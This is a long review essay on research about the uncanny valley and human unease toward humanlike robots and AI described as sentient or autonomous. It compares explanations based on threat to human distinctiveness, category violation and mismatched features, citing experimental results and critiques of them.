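The three kinds of robot ranked in the same order every time, which is unusual in this research. But the androids mostly scored close to 4, where people neither agree nor disagree. In the largest study they scored well below it, so Ferrari and colleagues go too far in concluding that people on average expected androids to have a negative impact on humans. The androids scored higher when the same people rated all three kinds of robot. Seeing the robots together may have made the androids' human looks more striking or revealed what the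 researchers expected to find.

### Whether looks or minds blur the line

Both teams also tested whether people worry about androids because they look human or because they seem to have minds. In the first Italian study, participants saw slightly more capacity for feeling in the androids (2.39 out of 7) than in the humanoids (1.80) or the mechanical robots (1.35). But when the researchers controlled for the type of robot, perceived capacity for feeling did not significantly predict damage (p > .19), while ratings of human appearance did.

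That comparison favored appearance because one of the three statements about appearance was a complaint: "I think the robot looks too much like a human." Someone who dislikes androids for any reason is likely to agree with it, so part of the link between appearance and damage comes from the wording of the questionnaire.

The Dutch studies also found more support for appearance than for experience or agency, though the results were somewhat mixed. The researchers compared two kinds of robot at a time and tested whether appearance, experience or agency explained why one kind blurred the line between humans and machines more. Appearance did so in eight of nine tests. Experience and agency did so in only four of twelve, and three of those four came from the last study.

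However, some of the nonsignificant results were very close to significance. When Müller and colleagues compared mechanical robots with androids in their second study, perceived experience accounted for an estimated 1.22 points of a 3.77-point difference in blurring. They used a strict 99 percent confidence interval because they were making several comparisons, and it ran from −0.01 to 2.26, just including zero. In their last study, the same comparison gave a significant result, with experience accounting for 0.89 points of a 3.68-point difference. They accept that their samples may have been too small to detect effects of perceived minds reliably.

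The researchers also tested appearance, experience and agency separately, and androids scored highest on all three, so each estimate may include some of the influence of the other two. Appearance probably mattered a great deal, and perceived minds may have mattered somewhat.

A photograph is a poor way to study how people react to machine minds. Nobody told these participants that a robot could feel or plan, and Müller and colleagues suggest that some of them could not imagine it. The best direct evidence that machines threaten human distinctiveness therefore concerns robots that look like people. It doesn't show whether Gray and Wegner's supercomputer, which did not look human, unsettled readers for the same reason.

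### What the mediation results can support

Both teams used mediation analysis to argue that androids seem damaging because they blur the line between humans and machines. In the second Italian study, controlling for blurring weakened the effect of robot type on perceived damage but did not remove it (F fell from 55.5 to 14.8, where a larger F means a clearer effect). In the Dutch studies, the remaining effect was no longer significant in most cases, which the researchers call full mediation.

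The term "full" overstates how conclusive the evidence is. In the first Dutch study, androids scored 2.10 points higher than mechanical robots for damage. The best estimate is that blurring accounted for all of this difference, but the confidence interval for the remainder reached 1.36 points, so the data do not rule out that blurring accounted for only about a third.

A larger sample would solve that problem, but the analysis would still be correlational, as it was for Kaspar. Participants reported blurring and damage in the same questionnaire, and "lessens the value of human existence" is close in meaning to a threat to human identity. People who simply found the androids repellent could have agreed with both sets of statements.

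A stronger test would vary the threat itself while people judge the same machine. *Our tools redefine what it means to be us* measured the threat in one of its three experiments and varied it in a later one, but it examined how people define humanity, not how uneasy a machine makes them.

Another problem is that the damage score combines a symbolic harm, lessening the value of human existence, with practical dangers, such as a robot controlling people or helping someone commit a crime. Ferrari and colleagues acknowledge this and report that all four statements followed a similar pattern. That makes the result more credible but doesn't help explain it, since people who feared only for their safety could have produced a good part of it.

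### Robots that outperform or disobey people

Other researchers have measured the two kinds of threat separately. An identity threat is symbolic and concerns human uniqueness. What psychologists call a realistic threat is practical and concerns jobs, resources and physical safety. (The name describes the subject of the fear and doesn't imply that the fear is justified.)

In *The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat*, Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues (2016) showed 311 Americans a four-minute documentary-style film. It included an interview with either Geminoid HI-2, an android copy of its engineer, or NAO, a small humanoid robot. Both robots spoke with the same recorded voice. Some viewers heard that new robots could outperform people at weight-lifting, tennis, chess and problem-solving. Others heard only that robots could do these things.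 Everyone then gave opinions about robots in general.

| What viewers saw and heard | Practical threat (1–7) | Identity threat (1–7) | Support for robotics research (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android, robots outperform people | 4.88 | 4.56 | 5.12 |
| NAO, robots outperform people | 4.25 | 3.65 | 5.85 |
| Android, no comparison with people | 4.33 | 3.87 | 5.94 |
| NAO, no comparison with people | 4.49 | 3.74 | 5.21 |

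The android increased both kinds of threat, but only among viewers who heard that robots outperform people (d of about 0.6 for identity threat and 0.5 for practical threat). Without that claim, the two robots had nearly the same effect. This fits poorly with the photograph studies, in which a human appearance was enough to increase threat. One reason may be that the two filmed robots differed less in human likeness. Pilot viewers rated Geminoid 5.10 out of 7 and NAO 4.05, whereas the Italian pilot ratings were 6.51 for androids and 3.76 for humanoids. Another possible reason is that the Americans judged robots in general rather than the one they had just seen.

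The experiment can't show which threat reduced support for research, because people who felt one tended to feel the other (a correlation of .65). Support was more strongly correlated with practical threat (−.45) than with identity threat (−.30). Of all the measures in these studies, support for research is the closest to an opinion on whether such machines should exist. But it is very different from a judgment about machine successors, because someone can want the government to pay for better robots without wanting robots to replace humanity.

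A later experiment, *Can we control it?* (Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck, 2017), varied the robots' independence rather than their appearance. One group of Americans watched a video of robots that could disregard human commands, and another watched robots that could only follow them. The first group saw robots in general as a greater threat, both practically and to human distinctiveness. They also had more negative attitudes toward robots and were more opposed to robotics research. Both kinds of threat statistically helped explain these attitudes and this opposition, but practical threat was often the stronger factor.

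A robot that can ignore orders is a practical danger, whatever it implies about human uniqueness, so identity threat may have risen with practical threat only because alarmed people agree with alarming statements. Grundke's Ellix experiments have the same ambiguity because they described only the robot without a mind as obedient. Independence also doesn't produce plain hostility. In *Robocalypse?*, 163 German students read about a robot called VIVA, and those who read that it was highly autonomous felt more torn about it, although they did not report more conflicting thoughts and feelings.

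After his first virtual reality experiment, Stein had mentioned injured pride and loss of control as possible causes of unease. In *Stay back, clever thing!*, Liebold, Ohler and Stein (2019) studied the two together. They had 125 people meet a virtual character that the participants believed was a fully autonomous system for assessing personality. Situational control and attitudes about human uniqueness both predicted how threatened people felt, and people who felt more threatened were more averse to the system.

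This result suggests that the two fears are distinct. But it comes from a path analysis, which fits several regressions together according to a diagram the researchers draw beforehand. Liebold and colleagues describe their support as correlational.

### Robots indistinguishable from people

If people object to robots mainly because of visible flaws, they should be at ease with a robot that looks perfectly human. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2025) tested this with 204 participants in *Anti-Robot Speciesism*. Two groups saw photographs of real people, but one group was told that these were humans and the other that they were advanced robots. A third group saw actual robots of the kind people tend to find uncanny.

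The researchers turned Gray and Wegner's three unease questions into a comfort score from 0 to 10. The photographs averaged 7.01 when participants thought they showed humans and 5.67 when they thought they showed robots (d = 0.54). The actual robots averaged 4.30. Since the photographs were the same, appearance can't explain why the supposed robots made people less comfortable. An objection to impostors would explain the difference, but so would shock at learning that a machine can look like this, or fear of being deceived.

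De Freitas and colleagues call the reaction anti-robot speciesism, by analogy with giving animals less moral weight because of their species. They argue that people deny humanlike qualities to robots because robots aren't biological, and also when it suits them. In one experiment, 201 people read about a health store employee, described either as a woman or as a robot indistinguishable from a human. The robot averaged 1.72 out of 10 for consciousness, a soul, empathy and the ability to experience meaning, and the woman averaged 7.01. People also rated the robot's service lower (5.27 against 6.83). In a similar experiment with 301 people, set in a pharmacy, the gap in comfort was much larger (5.35 against 9.11).

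The word "speciesism" is stronger than these two results support. The health store text described a robot that would look, move, talk and work like a human, but did not say it would be conscious. A reader who thinks a machine might do all this and feel nothing, as a philosophical zombie would, need not be prejudiced.

Another experiment gives better evidence that people deny minds to robots when it is convenient. The 519 participants who passed a comprehension check all read about robots indistinguishable from humans. Some also read that the robots worked in radioactive mines and died early from the damage, while others read that the robots wore out with age. Participants rated the mining robots' capacity to understand harm at 40 out of 100 on average, compared with 49 for the aging robots and 47 for robots described with no mention of death. Moral concern differed more, averaging 35 for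 the mining robots and about 50 for the others.

This is what we would expect if people play down a robot's mind to feel better about using it. But the effect on perceived mind was small (d of 0.25 to 0.30), and it accounted for only a quarter to a third of the fall in moral concern, according to the researchers' mediation figures. They did not measure whether anyone felt uncomfortable about the mines.

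Reactions to robots also depended on general attitudes toward their moral status. In a further experiment with a final sample of 610, participants rated statements such as "Morally, robots will always count for less than humans" two days before the main part. This delay makes it less likely that the robots influenced the answers, as they could have in the café study of belief in human uniqueness. The 65 percent who scored above 4.4 on the 11-point scale rated a store with a perfectly humanlike robot 1.27 points lower than one with a human employee. The rest rated the two about equally.

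So people who believe that humans matter more also tend to feel more uneasy about robots, at least when they know from the start that they are judging one. When participants first thought that the employee was human and only later learned that it was a robot, their attitudes made no significant difference. The scale also concerns what robots deserve, and someone can think that robots deserve nothing without feeling that they threaten human identity.

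### When the threat rises and discomfort falls

The most useful experiment in *Anti-Robot Speciesism* changed people's beliefs about machine minds and measured symbolic and practical threats separately. Two hundred people watched a professor argue either that robots could have conscious minds or that they could not, then wrote about why the argument was probably true. They all saw a picture of the humanoid robot Erica and answered questions on a scale from 0 to 10.

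| What participants rated | After "robots cannot have minds" | After "robots can have minds" |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that robots could have conscious minds | 3.02 | 6.36 |
| Comfort in a store staffed by such robots | 3.88 | 5.11 |
| Interest in one as a companion | 1.87 | 3.50 |
| Threat to human safety | 4.33 | 4.21 |
| Threat to human jobs | 6.35 | 6.09 |
| Blurring of the line between humans and machines | 4.08 | 5.06 |

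People who heard the argument for machine minds thought robots blurred the line between humans and machines more (p = .016), but they were also more comfortable with robots. Their fears about jobs and safety did not change significantly. If a threat to distinctiveness were the main cause of aversion, these people should have been less comfortable. De Freitas and colleagues infer that people's liking for robots with humanlike inner qualities outweighs the threat.

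There may also have been little threat to outweigh. The researchers measured it with a single question about blurring the line, and a person can agree that a robot blurs the line without being bothered by it. The experiment also had no group that heard neither argument, so the professor who denied machine minds may have made people less comfortable with robots, while the one who defended them may have had no effect. A person can also be comfortable with a robot in a store and still find it eerie. Yam and colleagues found that a message that robots lack feelings made humanoid robots less uncanny, which is hard to reconcile with this result unless the two measures capture different reactions.

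Even so, this result counts against the threat explanation, and it agrees with MacDorman's finding that people who came to believe more in machine sentience did not find robots eerier. It also helps to separate symbolic from practical threats. In the two American video experiments, both threats rose and support for robotics research fell. In this experiment, only the symbolic threat rose, and people became more comfortable. The experiments differ in too many ways to settle the matter, but together they suggest that fears about safety, jobs and control cause more of the resistance to robots than injured pride does.

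### Japan, the West and belief in human uniqueness

Stein and MacDorman suspect that Western worldviews encourage the sense of threat. If so, people should mind humanlike robots less in Japan, where Shinto tradition allows that objects can have spirits. De Freitas and colleagues, citing a 2022 paper by Castelo and Sarvary, write that people in cultures with Shinto beliefs perceive consciousness or souls in things that aren't alive. MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho had earlier suggested that East Asian cultures may be more tolerant of things that cross category boundaries.

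Comparisons of Japanese and Western participants mostly fail to show the expected difference. MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho measured Japanese and American attitudes toward robots with direct questions and implicit tests, and found few differences. Yogeeswaran and colleagues cite two other studies in which Japanese participants disliked androids more than Americans or Australians did.

The damage score in the Italian and Dutch studies is based partly on Japanese responses, since Kamide and colleagues built the underlying questionnaire after collecting comments from 900 Japanese people who had watched videos of humanoids and androids. Many of these people feared that such robots would serve evil ends or threaten human relations and human identity. Ferrari and colleagues note that Japanese participants also rated androids as a greater threat than humanoids. Worry about human identity is evidently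 not limited to Christian or Western societies.

This counts against a simple cultural version of the threat explanation, but not against the idea that beliefs about human uniqueness matter. Countries also differ in other ways, such as how many robots people have met, and a Japanese person can believe in spirits and still think that humans are special. Comparing individuals within one country is more informative. MacDorman and Entezari found that Americans who saw humans and robots as mutually exclusive categories felt more eeriness and less warmth toward androids. That result is correlational, as is the weak link between belief in human uniqueness and eeriness that Ratajczyk found in virtual reality. In Grundke's experiments, religiosity did not significantly affect how much more people disliked a robot with a mind than one without.

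### Redefining what is human

People can also defend human distinctiveness by changing which traits they consider essential to being human. Santoro and Monin found that news about AI has this effect. They started with 20 human attributes, and people thought AI was nearly as capable as humans on some, such as using logic and language, but far behind on others, such as personality and morality.

According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, about 800 people then read an article about either the AI revolution or the remarkable attributes of trees. Those who read about AI rated the distinctively human attributes as more essential to being human. Santoro and Monin call this the AI Effect.

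The readers gave more weight to whatever still set their group apart, as social identity theory predicts. This also fits the Chinese experiments in which people who read about capable robots considered agency less essential to humans. But an article about AI may prompt people to compare humans with machines and notice the differences without feeling threatened. And a change in how people define humanity does not show that they found any machine unsettling.

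People do not always defend human distinctiveness when machines seem humanlike. *AI-induced dehumanization* reports that when autonomous agents had social and emotional abilities, participants attributed more of a humanlike mind to them and then judged real people, including employees, to be less human. Participants emphasized the contrast with humans only when the agents had abilities incompatible with being human. These findings are consistent with the AI Effect, since people may think more highly of humanity in general but less of the individual workers they deal with.

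Santoro and Monin leave open whether people will get used to advances in AI or keep finding new ways to distinguish themselves from machines. The answer matters for Stein and MacDorman's forecast that unease will grow as AI improves. If people can stop treating planning as a mark of humanity and put more weight on feeling or morality, each advance may threaten them only until they adjust. A machine that seemed to feel would be harder to adjust to, because people would have fewer distinctively human traits left to emphasize.

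## Experiments on mixed categories and mismatched features

The category violation explanation doesn't require anyone to feel threatened. It covers two ideas that researchers often conflate. The first is that a thing feels eerie when people can't easily tell what it is. Ernst Jentsch proposed in 1906 that eerie feelings come most reliably from doubt about whether something is alive or human. The second is that a thing feels eerie when its parts clash, as when an artificial face has human eyes.

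*Reducing consistency in human realism increases the uncanny valley effect* (MacDorman and Chattopadhyay, 2016) distinguishes uncertainty about what a figure is, where information is missing, from a clash between its features, where information conflicts. On a dark street, someone may not know whether a figure is a person or a mannequin, although none of its features clash. A robot with a lifelike head on a bare metal body has features that clash badly, but nobody mistakes it for a person. A clash is also a kind of expectation mismatch, since a lifelike face leads people to expect lifelike eyes. Evidence that clashes cause unease therefore supports the expectation mismatch explanation at least as much as it supports category violation.

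### Blends of people and goats

Burleigh, Schoenherr and Lacroix (2013), in *Does the uncanny valley exist?*, suspected that a valley appears only when researchers blend two categories. In their first experiment, 162 students rated digital human faces that the researchers had made less human by changing their proportions and reducing their geometric detail, though every face was still recognizably human. Eeriness fell in a straight line as human likeness rose, and the line explained 83 to 91 percent of the variation in the average ratings. Curves fit no better after a penalty for their extra complexity.

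In the second experiment, 47 students rated faces that changed from human to goat-like in seven steps. A straight line explained 83 percent of the variation in eeriness, and a curve explained 91 percent. Most of the faces furthest from the line had scored between 3.75 and 4.5 out of 7 for human likeness, and they were eerier than the line predicted. Burleigh and colleagues concluded that faces halfway between two categories cause discomfort because they support two conflicting interpretations.

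The bump appeared only when the researchers plotted eeriness against the students' own ratings of human likeness. When they plotted it against the proportion of goat in each face, eeriness changed steadily. They also didn't ask the students to classify the faces as human or animal, so they had no measure of uncertainty about category. A half-goat face has clashing features as well as an unclear category, and either could have caused the extra eeriness.

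The same experiment tested an odd feature by making one eye look increasingly rolled back. Faces with a rolled-back eye averaged 5.97 out of 7 for eeriness when the skin was flat gray and 4.45 when it was most realistic, although Burleigh and colleagues had expected the eye to be most disturbing on the most human faces. Gray skin alone averaged 5.40.

### Sorting faces as real or computer-made

MacDorman and Chattopadhyay measured people's uncertainty about whether a picture was real. They used pictures of six people, a dog, a parrot and four objects, including a camera and a water lily. They laid each photograph over an exactly aligned computer model and varied how much of the photograph showed through, which avoids the ghostly artifacts of morphing. In some series, the whole picture changed from model to photograph at the same rate. In others, the eyes, eyelashes and mouth changed before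 or after the skin, nose and eyebrows. The 548 students each saw some of the series. They had three seconds to sort each picture as real or computer-animated, and later rated how eerie it was.

The fully computer-made pictures were the eeriest, even though the students sorted them fastest and with the most agreement. If uncertainty caused the unease, the hardest pictures to sort should have been the eeriest. Among the human faces, the hardest picture to sort was less eerie than the computer model by a d of 0.57 to 0.72, depending on the series.

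Mismatched features made human faces eerier. Averaged over mild and severe mismatches, the effect was d = 0.26 when the eyes and mouth were less real than the skin, and 0.13 when they were more real. For animals, the effects were 0.14 and 0.24, respectively. For objects, both were close to zero. MacDorman and Chattopadhyay had predicted this because they think the uncanny valley concerns only things that resemble people or their animal relatives.

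This is strong evidence that a face can be eerie without being hard to classify, but weaker evidence that clashing features are the main cause. The deliberate clashes had much smaller effects than the difference between a computer model and a half-real face. MacDorman and Chattopadhyay suggest that the models also contained unintended clashes, because skin is easier to model than eyes, but they call this an assumption. The clashing faces also looked less real overall than evenly blended ones. Since less real faces were generally eerier, this could account for some of the clashes' effect.

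Mathur, Reichling and colleagues (2020), in *Uncanny but not confusing*, reached a similar conclusion about uncertainty using 182 images of real robot and human faces. They tracked people's mouse movements as they sorted the faces, because someone torn between two answers tends to steer toward one before settling on the other. People did perceive a boundary between robots and humans, but the valley was closer to the mechanical end of the scale than that boundary. Mediation analysis showed no sign that confusion caused the dislike.

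That conflicts with Burleigh's result and with an earlier study by Mathur and Reichling. *Open-source software for mouse-tracking in Qualtrics to measure category competition* (2019) reports that robots in the valley caused the most confusion in that earlier study. The later studies deserve more weight than Burleigh's on this point because they measured how people classified the faces.

### Lifelike heads, metal bodies and black eyes

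Strait, Floerke and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Uncanny*, tried to vary the two factors separately. They showed 72 people photographs of 30 robots and 30 humans. Some robots were plainly mechanical, some had a lifelike head on a mechanical body, and some were androids that could pass for people. The humans were ordinary people, people with bionic limbs, and people wearing black contact lenses that covered the whole visible eye.

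| Photographs | Put in the wrong category | Atypicality | Eeriness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical robots | 0% | 2.37 | 2.50 |
| Robots with a lifelike head and mechanical body | 3% | 6.30 | 6.09 |
| Androids | 26% | 5.01 | 3.57 |
| Ordinary people | 0% | 1.22 | 1.26 |
| People with bionic limbs | 1% | 2.20 | 4.50 |
| People with black eyes | 14% | 6.49 | 6.05 |

Among the robots, mismatched features increased eeriness much more than ambiguity did. People misclassified about a quarter of the androids but found them only moderately eerier than the mechanical robots. They almost never misclassified the robots with mismatched heads and bodies, but rated them by far the eeriest. In line with these ratings, they chose to press a key that replaced the photograph with a blank screen for 46 percent of the mismatched robots, 32 percent of the androids and 30 percent of the mechanical robots.

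The results for humans seem to show the opposite, since the people with black eyes were both the most often misclassified and the eeriest. But participants also rated them the most atypical, so their eeriness could have come from either ambiguity or atypicality. Television dramas use black contact lenses to mark characters who aren't human, so participants may also have been reacting to a familiar sign of evil. Strait and colleagues conclude that both ambiguity and atypical features cause aversion, but accept that the result for humans is uncertain. The evidence for atypical features is considerably stronger than the evidence for ambiguity.

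### Cats, houses and nine theories

*Creepy cats and strange high houses* (Diel and MacDorman, 2021) compared nine kinds of theory in one experiment. The 136 participants rated five pictures of each of ten types on scales from 0 to 100. Six types were ordinary human faces, cat faces and houses, and versions of these with some parts turned upside down (the eyes and mouth of a face, or the door and windows of a house). The other four were distorted faces, disfigured faces, diseased body parts and "greebles," invented objects that belong to no familiar category.

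Turning parts upside down raised eeriness by 49 points for humans, 31 for cats and 13 for houses. The researchers then counted how many of nine such effects each theory predicted. Configural processing, the theory that people recognize familiar things by the arrangement of their parts and react badly when that arrangement is wrong, predicted eight. A theory that unusual features are eerie, especially in humanlike things, also predicted eight. Theories of mismatched features predicted six. Category uncertainty predicted three, or five in a version that gives special weight to boundaries such as the one between human and nonhuman.

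All nine effects occurred, so theories lost points only for effects they had not predicted. Some theories had wrongly ruled an effect out. For example, the theory that eeriness evolved to help people avoid unfit mates implies that only humanlike things can cause it, but cats and houses with upside-down parts were eerier than ordinary ones. Diel and MacDorman acknowledge that the totals depend on which hypotheses they chose, and that a low score doesn't refute a theory, because unease may have several causes. They decided for themselves which pictures fell between categories, without asking participants to classify any. They first write that a distorted human face could fall between human and nonhuman, but then score category uncertainty as if it made no prediction about distorted faces. Counting that prediction would raise its scores to four and six.

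The result for houses conflicts with MacDorman and Chattopadhyay's finding that clashing features make no difference to objects, perhaps because an upside-down door is a more obvious fault than a camera's slightly artificial lens. If so, a thing can be eerie without resembling a person or an animal, although the resemblance makes the effect stronger. Familiarity could explain both facts, because people know faces better than houses. *The deviation-from-familiarity effect* (2022) supports this with evidence that expertise in a category makes its deviant members more uncanny.

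### Prediction error and a worked example

Many of these researchers explain the effect of clashing features by prediction error, the difference between what the brain expects and the sensory input it receives. A humanlike feature leads the brain to expect the rest of the figure to be humanlike. An artificial feature violates that expectation, and the resulting error signal may produce the unease.

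*A Bayesian framework for the uncanny valley in humanoid robot design* (Honda, Shibano and Yanagisawa, 2026) models this mathematically. In the model, a typical robot scores 0 for human likeness and a typical person scores 10. The observer expects robots to vary widely (variance 10) and people to vary little (variance 1), and perceives every cue slightly imprecisely (variance 2). The surprise under a category is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability density that the category gives to what the observer sees, so less likely observations are more surprising. Starting from even odds, the observer works out the probabilities that the figure is a robot or a person, then averages the surprise under the two categories, weighted by those probabilities. Affinity falls as this average rises.

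Suppose someone sees a figure with a perfectly human face (10) and expects it to move like a human, but it moves like a typical robot (0). Neither category fits both features, because a person would be very unlikely to move that way and a robot would not be expected to have that face. The table, calculated from Honda and colleagues' equations and parameter values, compares this figure with others whose face and movement match.

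| Face | Movement | Probability that it is a robot | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | over 99.9% | 3.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.5% | 2.9 |
| 5 | 5 | 98.6% | 4.9 |
| 6.6 | 6.6 | 51% | 5.7 |
| 10 | 0 | 98.6% | 17.4 |

The human face with robotic movement is far more surprising than a figure that scores 5 for both, although it is no harder to classify, since each is almost certainly a robot. The figure that scores 6.6 for both is equally likely to be a robot or a person, yet its surprise is only 5.7. In the model, both ambiguity and mismatch cause surprise, but a severe mismatch causes much more, at least with these illustrative values.

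The model fits some of the evidence badly. When face and movement agree, it puts the bottom of the valley at about 6.4, almost exactly on the boundary between robot and person, but Mathur and colleagues found the bottom and the boundary in different places. In Honda and colleagues' own experiment, which did not test mismatch, 33 adults saw a picture of a robot and then rated how familiar a robot–human morph seemed, with either picture clear or blurred.

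Blurring the morphs reduced the drop in familiarity for in-between faces, as the model predicts, but blur also hides flaws, which could also explain the result. The model also predicts that blurring the robot picture would make in-between faces more acceptable by giving people a vaguer idea of what robots look like, but in-between faces did not become more acceptable. Honda and colleagues count their other three predictions as confirmed, including that a clear robot picture would help robot-like faces. The clear picture raised familiarity overall, but robot-like faces did not gain significantly more than others (p = .40).

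Surprise also can't be the whole explanation, because it is often pleasant. Diel and MacDorman point out that makeup and slightly enlarged eyes make a face less typical but more attractive. A theory based on prediction error still has to explain why some errors feel eerie.

### From clashing faces to clashing concepts

Gray and Wegner's supercomputer had no face, so none of its visible features could clash. In *A stimulus exposure of 50 ms elicits the uncanny valley effect*, 41 people reacted to faces in much the same way whether they saw them for 50 milliseconds or three seconds. This suggests that the reaction comes from a fast visual process, which a paragraph about a computer can't trigger. Diel and MacDorman did not test theories about perceived minds and warn that aversion to computers with feelings may have a different mechanism.

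Unease about a described robot mind seems to depend much more on what people already think of robots than unease about a robot's picture does. Strait and colleagues calculated 48 correlations between people's attitudes toward robots and their reactions to photographs of robots, and none was significant. The largest correlation for eeriness was .18. In Grundke's experiments, which described a robot called Ellix, the link between negative attitudes and unease was equivalent to a correlation of about .5. A correlation that large would almost certainly have been detected in Strait's sample of 72 people.

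Strait and colleagues also infer that the uncanny valley is not learned and is unlikely to fade with exposure. Their data don't support this, because people's attitudes toward robots are a poor measure of how many they have met. The inference also fits poorly with the finding that humanlike robots unsettle older children but not younger ones.

To explain unease about described minds, the category violation theory has to appeal to concepts. Readers of the supercomputer text knew they were reading about a computer, but the idea of a computer clashed with the idea of something that feels hunger. This explanation is very close to Gray and Wegner's claim that people don't expect machines to feel. MacDorman and Chattopadhyay distinguish such a conflict between beliefs from a conflict between perceptions. They note that conflicting beliefs cause discomfort, which people reduce by changing their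 beliefs, but don't necessarily cause a cold, eerie feeling. The readers did say that they felt "creeped out," so a conceptual version of the theory would have to explain why this conflict between beliefs feels eerie when others don't.

The two explanations still differ, because something can be unexpected but easy to classify, like a white raven. If category violation causes the unease, it should peak for machines that people can't classify, perhaps those with a few faint feelings, and should be strongest in people who think nothing can be both a machine and a person. Burleigh and colleagues suggest the second prediction holds for faces. If expectation mismatch causes the unease, it should keep growing as a machine departs further from what people expect, even if they remain sure that it is a machine.

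One result counts somewhat against category violation as an explanation for aversion to machines with minds. In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, people who heard an argument that robots could have minds thought more strongly that robots blurred the line with humans, yet they were more comfortable with robots. However, people can agree that robots blur this line and still be able to classify a robot.

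A proper test would describe the same computer to everyone after varying what they are told about how clear its category is and how common such machines are. One group could read that sentient machines are extremely rare but are a recognized kind of machine, with agreed tests for membership. A second group could read that many machines have feelings but that experts can't agree whether to class them as machines or persons. The category violation account predicts more unease in the second group, and the expectation mismatch account predicts more in the first. Readers would also say what they thought the computer was and how sure they were. Using several versions of the computer, from one with no feelings to one with the full human range, would show whether unease peaks in the middle.

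Parts of this design exist in research on appearance. Diel and MacDorman propose training people to recognize a new category and measuring their unease before and after. In *A reappraisal of the uncanny valley*, Burleigh and Schoenherr (2015) asked whether people dislike humanlike images because the images sit at a category boundary or because people have rarely seen anything like them. The experiments on described minds by Gray and Wegner, Appel and Grundke did not separate these explanations, because the machine with feelings was always both less expected and harder to categorize as a machine.

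## Reactions to AI without a body that is said to be sentient

A chatbot has no face or limbs that could clash with one another, so unease about one must come from what people believe about its mind or from how it talks. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports that Stein and other researchers found that a complex AI made people uneasy whether or not it had a human body, while a simple algorithm did so only when it had one.

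However, a complex AI does not necessarily have feelings. Pauketat and colleagues' own experiments did describe a sentient AI and, with 2,702 participants, were much larger than the earlier vignette experiments. But the experiments measured how threatening people find AI, not how eerie they find it.

### An assistant that enjoys a breeze

The participants in all four preregistered experiments were Americans recruited through Prolific. They read about Corion, an imaginary "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations, solves problems, and finds and summarizes information. When described as autonomous, Corion could turn itself on at any time and had recently stopped its calculations to read about wind and heat. When described as sentient, it had a wide range of moods. It had felt intense pleasure when a cool breeze entered the room, and stayed mildly content long afterward. In matching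 texts, Corion lacked these abilities.

The first experiment (254 people) varied only Corion's autonomy, and the second (256 people) varied only its sentience. The third (741 people) and fourth (1,451 people) combined the texts to describe Corion as autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Participants rated Corion's mind and then gave their opinions about robots and AI in general.

The table shows how much each ability changed the ratings, as an effect size d. The figures for the third and fourth experiments are calculated from the published test statistics. An asterisk marks effects that are not statistically significant.

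| What participants rated | Autonomy, 1st | Autonomy, 3rd | Autonomy, 4th | Sentience, 2nd | Sentience, 3rd | Sentience, 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corion's mind | 1.47 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 2.14 | 2.48 | 1.96 |
| How well AI should be treated | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.24* | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Whether fairness applies to AI | 0.33 | 0.14* | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Harm from AI | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.32 | under 0.1* | under 0.1* |
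| Support for bans on advanced AI | 0.12* | under 0.1* | under 0.1* | 0.30 | −0.15 | under 0.1* |

Sentience increased people's belief that Corion had a mind far more than autonomy did. It also raised moral consideration more in the two experiments that varied both abilities, though only slightly more in the larger one. In the first two experiments, autonomy had the larger effect on both moral measures. In the fourth, either ability alone raised moral consideration, and having both did not raise it significantly further.

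Autonomy slightly increased perceived harm in every experiment, while sentience increased it only in the second. Sentience increased support for bans in the first experiment, decreased it in the second, and had no effect in the third. The average of these three effects, weighted by sample size, is almost exactly zero.

Pauketat and colleagues also combined 42 effects from the four experiments and found that sentience changed reactions more than autonomy did (an average d of 0.90 compared with 0.70). These averages are a poor guide to how people feel about sentient AI because they include effects on whether readers noticed what the text had told them, which were by far the largest. They also don't show that autonomy had more effect than sentience on how threatening the AI seemed.

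### Why sentience seemed threatening only once

The researchers first suspected that the third experiment had confused people by labeling autonomy and sentience as separate. They removed the labels for the fourth, but sentience still had no significant effect on perceived harm. They also note that they ran the third experiment after the release of ChatGPT, when news coverage of AI had changed.

More likely, people assume a sentient machine is autonomous unless told otherwise, which is also the explanation the researchers favor. In their pilot studies, people associated sentience mainly with feelings, but also with free will, self-awareness and humanlike intelligence. In the second experiment, the sentient Corion scored about 37 points higher out of 100 for autonomy than the Corion without feelings, although the text described its senses and moods, not its independence.

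This assumption could explain roughly half of the 0.53 points that sentience added to perceived harm in the second experiment. In the first experiment, the autonomy text raised perceived autonomy by 63 points and perceived harm by 0.48 points on a 7-point scale. At the same rate, a 37-point rise in perceived autonomy would add about 0.28 points of perceived harm. In the later experiments, every text stated how autonomous Corion was, which left readers less to assume, and the effect of sentience on perceived harm disappeared.

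In Gray and Wegner's older vignettes, the feeling supercomputer was rated no more autonomous than the ordinary one, so assumed autonomy can't easily explain why it was eerie. But their readers learned that the computer felt hunger and fear, whereas Corion mostly felt pleasure. Corion, which is close to the contented machine their experiment lacked, did not seem threatening. This is some evidence that unpleasant feelings, which could give a machine a motive, matter more than feelings in general.

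The story that everyone read after learning about Corion's abilities complicates the comparison. In it, Corion's boss blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime while its colleagues stopped. A sentient assistant would presumably mind this more than an unfeeling one, so sympathy may have raised moral consideration for the sentient Corion and made it seem less threatening. The autonomous Corion had also just abandoned its assigned work, which gave readers a practical reason to worry, as did the robots in earlier videos that could disregard commands.

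### Threat and eeriness

The harm score averaged answers to three statements, such as "Robots/AIs may be harmful to future generations of people." It measured a belief about what a whole class of machines will do. Eeriness is a feeling about a particular machine, and a person can have it without expecting any harm, just as a harmless wax figure can be creepy. People can also expect harm from something without finding it eerie, as most would if a rise in interest rates threatened their home.

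Researchers sometimes treat eeriness and threat as interchangeable. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* criticizes a 2023 study of industrial robots for reporting an uncanny valley without measuring eeriness directly. The study based its claim on the finding that more humanlike robots seemed more threatening. Some of the workers in the study may simply have feared for their jobs, since the robots that seemed more competent also seemed more threatening.

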